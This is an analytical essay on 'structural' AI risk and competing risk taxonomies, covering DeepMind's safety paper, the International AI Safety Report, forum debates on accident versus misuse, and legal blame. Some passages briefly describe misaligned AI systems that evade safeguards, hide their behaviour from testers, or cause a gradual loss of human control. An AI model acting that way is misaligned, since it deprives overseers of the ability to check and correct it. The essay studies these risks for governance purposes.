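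The framework is conceptual. Kilian proposes an index that would track how fast AI spreads, how deeply companies and armed forces integrate it, how well policy keeps up, and how dependent people become. He also proposes simulations in which artificial companies, states and malicious actors interact over hundreds or thousands of runs. He has not built the index or run the simulations, so the framework can suggest where a loop might exist but not how strong it is.

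*The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (Pilditch, 2024), from the same institute, examined a single loop more closely. Pilditch was concerned about governments and companies that use language models to help make decisions about an uncertain future. Mistakes in such decisions are hard to detect, so users may trust the models too much and reduce oversight, which makes the next mistake harder to detect. Widespread use then looks like evidence that the models work. Models have improved greatly since 2024, but the loop remains as long as their long-range advice is hard to check. Pilditch also points out that such loops can be useful, because organisations that copy each other's bad habits may also copy good ones.

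### Google DeepMind's four areas

The idea reached a leading AI developer's safety plans in April 2025. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out how Google DeepMind intends to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that at least matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They cite the 2019 essay, and Dafoe is one of the paper's 30 authors, so the essay certainly influenced the paper, although it is unclear from the author list who wrote the passages on structural risk.

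They describe four areas of risk:

- **Misuse:** a user intentionally gets an AI system to cause harm against the developer's wishes.
- **Misalignment:** the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend.
- **Mistakes:** the system causes harm without knowing that it will, as when an AI running a power grid overloads a line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance.
- **Structural risks:** harm comes from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems, and no single agent is at fault.

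Shah and colleagues split the essay's accidents into two areas, misalignment and mistakes, because they group risks by remedy. A misaligned system may act like an adversary and try to evade its safeguards, while ordinary testing can catch many mistakes. They say the scheme is "not a categorization", since the areas overlap and do not cover everything.

The rest of the paper deals with misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues set mistakes aside because they expect standard safety engineering to make severe harm from them unlikely. They set structural risks aside because these are a much bigger category, each may need its own approach, and many require new norms or institutions that an AI developer would find hard to create. People may also disagree politically about what would count as a solution.

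This is consistent with Zwetsloot and Dafoe's view that acting alone often achieves little. But an AI developer is also a competitor, and its decisions about speed and safety are part of the pressure on the others. Shah and colleagues recognise this, and hope their paper will help build agreement on standards and so prevent "a potential race to the bottom on safety". They also suggest that better alignment techniques would help governments, because regulators could then require models to follow rules that are hard to specify exactly.

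Shah and colleagues discuss some of the 2019 essay's concerns under headings other than structural risk. They say that severe harm from mistakes is more plausible in military uses, where competition could lead armed forces to deploy AI despite the risks. The essay had used the same worry, raised by Robert Work about autonomous weapons, to illustrate structural pressure.

### Two definitions in one paper

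In their summary, Shah and colleagues define structural risks as harms that arise when several people, organisations or AI systems interact, and that no one could have prevented just by changing one person's behaviour or by aligning or better controlling a single AI system. This restates the essay's counterfactual test and extends it to AI systems.

Shah and colleagues' test is also stricter in one respect. The essay's test concerns the overall level of risk, while Shah and colleagues ask whether a change in one agent would have prevented the particular harm. An attentive operator would probably have prevented the Uber crash of 2018, so the crash does not count as structural under their test, even though the risk of a similar crash would have remained.

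Their later chapter on risk areas defines structural risks differently, as harms that no human or AI intends and whose causes extend over a period long enough that there is in principle plenty of time to counteract them. This separates them from misuse and misalignment, which involve intent, and from mistakes, in which a short series of outputs does the damage. The definition doesn't require several agents, or incentives that push them towards harm.

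The two definitions give different answers for several cases.

| Case | Would changing one agent have failed to prevent it? | Was it unintended and slow? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear crisis after AI exposes hidden missiles | Yes, if the rival might strike anyway | No, the crisis is fast and the strike deliberate |
| "Flash Crash" of 2010, when US share prices plunged within minutes | Arguably, because many traders and trading systems interacted | No |
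| Climate change from combustion engines | Yes | Yes |
| A person who neglects friends for an AI companion | Often no, because that person or the company could change course | Yes |

The nuclear case is the most awkward, because the idea of structural risk was partly built on it. It arguably counts as slow, because states would need years to develop the tracking technology and could use that time to negotiate limits, but most disasters have slow causes if one looks back far enough. Uber chose to have one operator in each car about five months before its crash, and Boeing's troubles with the 737 MAX began years before the accidents. If slow background causes are enough, the definition no longer separates structural risks from mistakes. Requiring the harmful events themselves to be slow would exclude crises in which people have little time to think, which are among the most dangerous structural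 cases.

The chapter's examples have also moved away from incentives. Shah and colleagues list AI companions that distract people from real relationships, work by AI that undermines people's sense of achievement, and the possibility that AI systems are conscious and deserve moral consideration. Competition need not cause any of these problems. For example, the question of AI consciousness would arise even if only one company built AI. The list also includes a gradual loss of human control over politics and the economy, and AI that upsets the balance between attack and defence by making deniable attacks easier. This last example is close to the 2019 essay, but the list omits a race between developers, which was central to the essay.

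Shah and colleagues present these as problems that others have raised, and say that some may not count as severe harm. The chapter defines structural harm mainly by elimination, as harm that is neither deliberate nor sudden. That is a reasonable way to mark what a technical plan leaves out, but it is less useful to a government that wants to know which pressures to change.

The heading that no single agent is "at fault" adds the idea of blame, which is distinct from control. Two companies that both cut safety tests may both deserve blame, although neither could have ended the race alone. Rohin Shah, the Google DeepMind paper's lead author, had earlier commented on David Krueger's post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* that the term "structural risk" suggested to him that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong.

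*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, uses the same four labels. Stein examined more than 177,000 tools that let AI agents read information or act outside their own software. Tools for taking action, such as editing files or sending money, rose from 27% to 65% of use between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein's structural risks include agents that flood emergency phone lines and "agent bank runs", in which many agents withdraw money at once. An agent bank run could be over in minutes, so it fits the Google DeepMind summary much better than it fits the later chapter.

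Stein wrote in March 2026 that the structural risks of agents were "mostly theoretical" and had not yet materialised. Four months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, but this is not a clear counterexample, because OpenAI could have prevented the break-in on its own with better containment.

### Systemic risk

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February, also divides risks into three groups: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It defines systemic risks as those that result from the widespread deployment of highly capable general-purpose AI across society and the economy. It covers two of them, effects on jobs and threats to human autonomy.

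Zwetsloot and Dafoe had also mentioned machines replacing workers. But nuclear instability does not fit the new definition well, since one state could cause it with a specialised system that nobody else uses. Bengio and colleagues discuss competitive pressure in a separate chapter on managing risk, and warn that the pace of development can lead companies to put speed ahead of safety. They therefore separate the two halves of the structural perspective, treating AI's effects on society as a kind of risk and society's effects on AI development as an obstacle to reducing risk.

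Their evidence on systemic risks runs to the end of November 2025. They found no effect on overall employment, but some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in occupations such as writing. Apps that offer AI companions had tens of millions of users, a small share of whom showed signs of increased loneliness and reduced social contact. These harms have begun to appear, so they are easier to study than a nuclear crisis that may never happen.

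The EU's AI Act gives "systemic risk" another meaning. Bengio and colleagues explain that the Act uses the term for general-purpose models that pose "risks of large-scale harm", so it depends on the scale of the harm. If a terrorist used a model to develop a biological weapon, the danger could be systemic under the Act, but Bengio and colleagues would class it as malicious use. A company can therefore meet its legal duties on systemic risk without dealing with job losses or declining autonomy, let alone an AI race.

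The 2019 essay's influence is harder to trace in the safety report than in Google DeepMind's paper. Dafoe was an informal reviewer of the report, and Ben Bucknall, who had credited the essay in 2022, led one of its chapters. They may have introduced the idea, but more than 100 experts contributed, and a third category for wider social effects is an obvious addition to misuse and malfunctions.

Two other works resemble the structural perspective but don't use its name for their categories. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats race dynamics as a "risk amplifier", which makes other dangers more likely or more severe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, includes a category for risks from interacting AI systems, caused by their incentives or by the way the whole system is arranged. One of the experts doubted that interacting systems belonged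 in their own category, calling them "more a catalyst of other risks". People studied arms races and collective action long before 2019, so these similarities are weak evidence that the 2019 framing influenced either work.

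## Is the division into accidents, misuse and structure sound?

Treating structural risks as a third category requires telling them apart from accidents and misuse. Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone broadly agreed with the 2019 essay but found this hard to do. In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, they pointed out that a risk usually called an accident or misuse can also have structural causes, such as developers' incentive to skimp on safety.

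They therefore treated structure as a perspective one can take on any risk. On this view, one can ask how much a particular danger would shrink if people's incentives changed, but it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, or how much effort should go into structural risk rather than the other kinds.

In an invented example, a car company has careless engineers and faces heavy competitive pressure, and its chance of a fatal crash this year is 20%. Removing the pressure alone would cut that to 5%, hiring careful engineers alone would cut it to 4%, and doing both would cut it to 1%. The first change would eliminate 75% of the risk and the second 80%. These figures can't be the structural and accidental shares of the risk, because they add up to 155%. Most of the risk comes from the combination of carelessness and pressure. Both figures would still help the company or a regulator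 decide what to change.

### Mixed causes

Clarke and Whittlestone still thought two groups of risks were worth picking out. The first is "AI risks with structural causes". For example, researchers might release language models to improve their reputations, and other people might then use the models to spread misinformation. Competent and well-meaning people might also gradually lose control by handing more and more decisions to AI because they would otherwise fall behind. The second group is non-AI risks partly caused by AI, where the final harm need not involve AI. For example, a nuclear war might start because AI exposed hidden missiles, or somebody might abuse a dangerous biotechnology that AI helped scientists develop sooner.

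These groups match the essay's two questions, how structure affects AI and how AI affects structure, and both groups overlap with accidents and misuse. The misinformation and biotechnology examples involve malice. The gradual loss of control can happen without malice or incompetence, so it supports the essay's claim that accidents and misuse don't cover every risk.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe used the Uber crash as an example of an accident with structural causes. David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, objected in a comment that it was wrong to call the crash simply an accident. Krueger found it hard to imagine that engineers could disable an emergency brake to make their car look better without realising that this made it less safe. Clarke replied that the post had also pointed to bad incentives. When something goes wrong, Clarke wrote, the cause can be malintent, incompetence or incentives, and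 "often it's a complicated mixture of all three". One could name each case after what "mostly" caused it, but it is unclear what "mostly" would mean, and Clarke had come to think that the exercise added confusion.

Both relied on the press account of the brakes, which the official investigation did little to support. But Clarke's point also holds on the investigators' account, in which the operator was watching her phone, Uber had removed the second person from the car, and Arizona had asked for no safety plan. An analyst has no evidence for how to weigh these factors against each other, and so can't settle whether the crash was "mostly" an accident.

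How much the overlap matters depends on what the categories are for. A safety team that uses them as a checklist loses little if the same danger comes up twice. But a funder who divides a budget between them, or a researcher who estimates the size of each, will count some dangers twice. Zwetsloot and Dafoe offered the structural perspective as a complement to accidents and misuse, so the overlap is mainly a problem for those who later made structure a category.

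One alternative is to describe each risk by several features. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses seven, including whether anyone intended the harm, whether one agent or several caused it, whether the causes form a simple chain or feed back on each other, and whether the harm reaches outsiders. The choice between accident and misuse then depends only on intent, and a risk can be both unintended and structural.

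Chin ties the word "structural" mainly to feedback and other non-linear causes. Other writers have also used it for harm that involves several agents, falls on outsiders or arrives late, and harm can have one of these features without the others. For example, two companies can race without any feedback between them if each expects the other to go fast. But Chin's seven features are harder to remember than "accidents, misuse and structure", and Chin classes intent only as intentional or unintentional, which leaves no category for someone who knew the danger and went ahead anyway.

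### Who gets the blame?

In *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, posted in January 2023, Krueger argued that most existential risk from AI is structural, "like climate change". He expects companies to deploy AI recklessly unless regulation stops them, because they would bear only part of the harm from a disaster. In his view, calling the result an accident makes it sound unpredictable and excuses developers who should have known better, some of whom almost certainly did. The word "misuse" suggests a supervillain, but he wrote that almost nobody wants to destroy the world. He thinks the main problem is that most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk of catastrophe for a large personal benefit. He later added that he objected less to the two words than to treating them as the only options.

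Several commenters did not think the word "accident" excuses anyone. Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, gave the example of the US presidential commission on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The commission assigned plenty of blame. But Olivier Coutu said people who work on road safety are giving up the word because it suggests nobody was at fault.

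Later usage in AI research gives Krueger some support. *The AI Risk Spectrum* defines accidents as unintentional failures that happen even though developers mean well and follow "reasonable safety practices". This is the innocent sense that worried him, and it would exclude many famous accidents. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, reviewed disasters including Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and argue that people typically knew about the hazards beforehand but did not act, for social, political and economic reasons. Their review shows that a disaster can be both unintended and foreseen, but not how common this is, because they chose well-known cases to draw lessons from.

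Shah's other worry was that "structural" sounds as though no one was in the wrong. *No One to Blame* (2026) describes how this can happen inside an organisation when several teams and levels of management share responsibility so diffusely that nobody can identify one person who is answerable. Krueger conceded that there was a rhetorical case against the label but still preferred it, because without it people might conclude that developers only need to be more careful, and overlook the incentives to be less careful.

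Blame can also fall too heavily on one person, as in the Uber case. Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide. Kroll and colleagues call her a "moral crumple zone", a term for a person who takes the blame when a larger system fails. They also describe organisations that operate dangerous technology with a good safety record. These organisations investigate failures to improve the system and don't rely mainly on punishing individuals, but they make clear in advance who is accountable for each decision. A structural explanation need not excuse anyone if people separate what caused a harm from who should answer for it.

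### The legal scale

Krueger took a better vocabulary for blame from the law, which has several levels between malice and bad luck. The table applies his summary of these levels to a scenario from Abungu's *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (2026), in which an AI agent that controls household appliances turns on a stove while the resident is asleep and starts a fire.

| Legal term | What the developer wanted or knew |
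|---|---|
| Intent | It wanted the fire |
| Oblique intent | It wanted something else, such as sales, but knew that fires would result |
| Recklessness | It knew there was a chance of fires and released the agent anyway |
| Negligence | It did not know, but should have |
| Accident | Nobody could have expected it to know |

The division into accidents, misuse and structure lacks the three middle levels. In all three, the developer did not want the fire, so each would be an accident under the essay's broad definition, although a court might treat them very differently. The scale draws attention to what the developer knew, and investigators can look for evidence of that in emails and test results.

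For AI agents, though, the boundary between negligence and accident depends on how specifically one describes the danger. It is easy to foresee that an agent in charge of a stove might start a fire, but it may be impossible to foresee the particular chain of errors that causes one. Abungu expects injured people to describe the risk in general terms and developers to describe it in detail, and warns that developers could escape liability because their systems are unpredictable.

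Abungu answers that developers helped create this unpredictability by choosing accuracy and efficiency over systems that people can understand. Where American courts use foreseeability to decide whether a developer owed anyone a duty of care, they should treat it as foreseeable that autonomous agents may injure people through misalignment, malfunction or misuse. They would still examine the details when deciding whether the developer was careless and whether its carelessness caused the injury. This would make it harder for a developer to avoid a case simply by calling the harm an accident.

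Legal terms may work less well as names for kinds of AI risk. When another commenter suggested "recklessness", Rob Bensinger replied that a researcher who does not feel reckless would conclude that the warning was for somebody else. He also thought the term would draw attention to developers' psychology and away from the AI's properties.

The scale also has a gap, because it judges one party at a time. A developer that knowingly releases a dangerous system is reckless whether it has ten rivals or none, so a government can't use the scale to work out whether punishing that developer would make the next release any safer. *TASRA* (2023), a classification of large-scale harms from AI, tries to cover both individual blame and structure. Its first test is whether any one group is primarily accountable for the technology. If none is, the harm belongs under "diffusion of responsibility". Otherwise,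 it belongs under one of several other types, including "willful indifference", which covers creators who expect harm as a side effect of pursuing profit or influence.

### Where does misalignment belong?

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's definition of accident risk covers any harm from an AI system behaving in ways nobody intended, so it includes misalignment. The word was already used this broadly. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) included harmful behaviour that can result when designers give a system the wrong objective among accidents, and treated accidents as practical machine learning problems that researchers could discuss without imagining a superintelligence.

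"Accident" is an odd word for harm that a misaligned system causes knowingly. A car that malfunctions by mistaking a pedestrian for a bicycle will not resist attempts to correct it, whereas a capable misaligned system might hide its behaviour from the people testing it.

Byrnes defended the broad category, but not its name. He wanted to separate an AI doing what its designers intended from an AI doing what they never wanted. In his experience, people who hear that AI might kill everyone assume that somebody would have to order it to, and he needed a way to say otherwise. Bensinger added that a would-be dictator's failure to align his AI counts as an accident, because his wishes make no difference once he cannot control it.

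Byrnes nonetheless agreed that accident versus misuse is a poor dichotomy. He imagined a war between two countries in which the generals on both sides use AI to try to win, and humanity dies in the crossfire. The systems do what the generals want, and neither side is necessarily a bad actor. Krueger replied that it would be odd to say the designers had intended that outcome, so even the line between intended and unintended behaviour is blurred. Byrnes regarded such cases as exceptions. His distinction is useful to an engineer who wants to know whether a system is under control, but less useful for explaining the war, because humanity dies even though both systems are under control.

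Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, took misalignment out of the accident category. They proposed four sources of risk and gave each a type of cause:

- **Malicious use** has an intentional cause.
- **AI race** has an "environmental/structural" cause, because competition pushes companies and states to deploy unsafe systems or hand control to AI.
- **Organizational risks** have an accidental cause, such as a weak safety culture in a company that builds complex systems.
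- **Rogue AIs** have an internal cause, the difficulty of controlling systems more intelligent than people.

These categories lead to fairly distinct remedies. For races, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest safety regulation, international coordination and public control of general-purpose AI. For organisations, they suggest audits, several layers of defence and better information security. For rogue AIs, they mainly propose technical research. The 2019 category of "accidents" would have grouped the technical research with the audits.

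The overlaps remain, however. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss malicious people stealing a model under organizational risks, and military accidents that escalate under the AI race. Under malicious use, they include a well-meaning research team that publishes a model others could use to make bioweapons. People could also lose control of AI either by giving it up gradually in a race or by having a rogue system take it.

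Writers also disagree about where organisational failure belongs. Hendrycks and colleagues use Challenger and Three Mile Island to illustrate organisational risks, which they class as accidental. Barkett and colleagues study the same two disasters and call the mechanisms behind them "structural". They count pressures within an organisation as structural, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe did when they mentioned the Uber engineers' careers, while Hendrycks and colleagues reserve the term for competition between organisations.

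### Who counts as one agent?

The counterfactual test, meant to settle such questions, is whether the risk would have been much the same if one agent had behaved differently. But the answer depends on who counts as an agent, as the Uber crash shows.

| Agent who behaves differently | Would the risk of similar crashes have fallen much? |
|---|---|
| The operator | No, because other operators also used their phones |
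| Uber | Yes, and after the crash it reduced the risk on its own |
| Arizona's government | Probably, if it had required permits and operator training |

The risk was structural if only individual employees count as agents, but not if companies count too. Shah and colleagues' version of the test refers to one "person", which seems to exclude companies and governments. But a chief executive who orders a second operator into every car is one person, and so is a governor who signs a safety law, so the test still covers their decisions.

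The difficulty is worse if regulators count as agents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe name legislatures, agencies and courts as the usual means of changing structural pressures within a country. A change in a legislature's behaviour could greatly reduce many of the risks these pressures create, so if a legislature is an agent, the test would imply that those risks were never structural. In the race between two developers described earlier, one developer that slows down alone reduces the chance of an accident only from 20% to 17%, while a regulator that makes both slow down reduces it to 5%. Under the test, the risk from this race is therefore structural only if the regulator does not count as an agent.

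A stricter version of the test avoids this result by changing only what one agent does and leaving everyone else's options and rewards alone. It allows a developer to slow down, because its rival can still gain by going fast, but it excludes a regulator fining fast developers, because that changes their rewards, which is a change to the structure. This version is probably close to what Zwetsloot and Dafoe had in mind, since they contrasted institutions with the engineer and the malicious individual.

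But regulators can also be under pressure. A state that wants to attract car companies may hesitate to demand more than its neighbours do, and a new governor would face the same temptation. The regulator is then part of a race between states, even though it isn't part of the race between companies. An analyst can still use the test, but has to say first which agents are included and which conditions stay fixed, because two careful people could choose differently and reach opposite verdicts on the same risk.

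Much also depends on whether the test concerns an event or a level of risk, as an incident from the Cuban Missile Crisis shows. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that in October 1962, American ships were dropping depth charges near a Soviet submarine that had lost radio contact. Its captain and political officer agreed to launch a nuclear torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, the flotilla's commander, happened to be on board and talked the captain out of it.

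If the torpedo had started a war, the captain could have prevented it by deciding differently, so the war would not have been structural under Shah and colleagues' test. Most wars involve somebody who could have refused an order. But replacing that captain would have done little to reduce the danger of two nuclear powers confronting each other at sea with poor communications. The essay's question about the overall level of risk is therefore better for policy, though harder to answer.

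### Is the category too broad to act on?

*TASRA* proposes judging any classification by whether it reveals new risks or suggests helpful interventions. Sorting AI harms by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month would cover every case but do neither. The structural perspective helps reveal risks, because it draws attention to dangers such as nuclear instability that involve no malfunction or malice. Structural risk as a category is less helpful for suggesting interventions, because the risks it covers call for remedies with little in common, such as a missile treaty, support for people who lose their jobs and a limit on automated bank withdrawals.

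The breadth of the structural category also makes it hard to say whether the risks are real, because no single piece of evidence could confirm or refute the whole category. Stein called the structural risks of agents "mostly theoretical" but also writes that some structural changes are already visible in the job market for entry-level software developers. Both statements can be true, because the category includes both a shift in hiring and a run on a bank.

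Stein counted publicly available tools and their downloads, which are better evidence of what agents could do than of what they did. The study did not measure risks directly, but it does suggest how to study a narrower danger, the one from automated payments. The number of servers that let agents make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Stein proposes tracking what share of transactions agents make, how concentrated those transactions are in particular markets or periods, and whether agents tend to act at the same time. Researchers could then look for the point at which automated transfers might set off a cascade. A claim about that threshold would be easier to prove wrong than a general claim about structural risk.

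Grouping these dangers together may also make them easier to set aside. If a category includes problems that no company can solve, a company can set aside the whole category in a paragraph, including any parts it could address. Google DeepMind's safety plan leaves structural risks out of its main strategy, although the company's own pace affects the AI race. The company might have found it harder to explain separately why it would not address the race, job losses and agent bank runs.

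This is an inference from how the risks are arranged, and nobody appears to have tested it. Google DeepMind would probably have left job losses out of a technical plan under any heading, and Shah and colleagues say that much of their technical work will also help with structural risks. The label may have brought attention to problems that developers would otherwise have ignored. But responsibility for a specific danger is easier to assign. Stein's institute is already working with the Bank of England on monitoring agents' payments, whereas it is hard to say which body would be responsible for structural risk.
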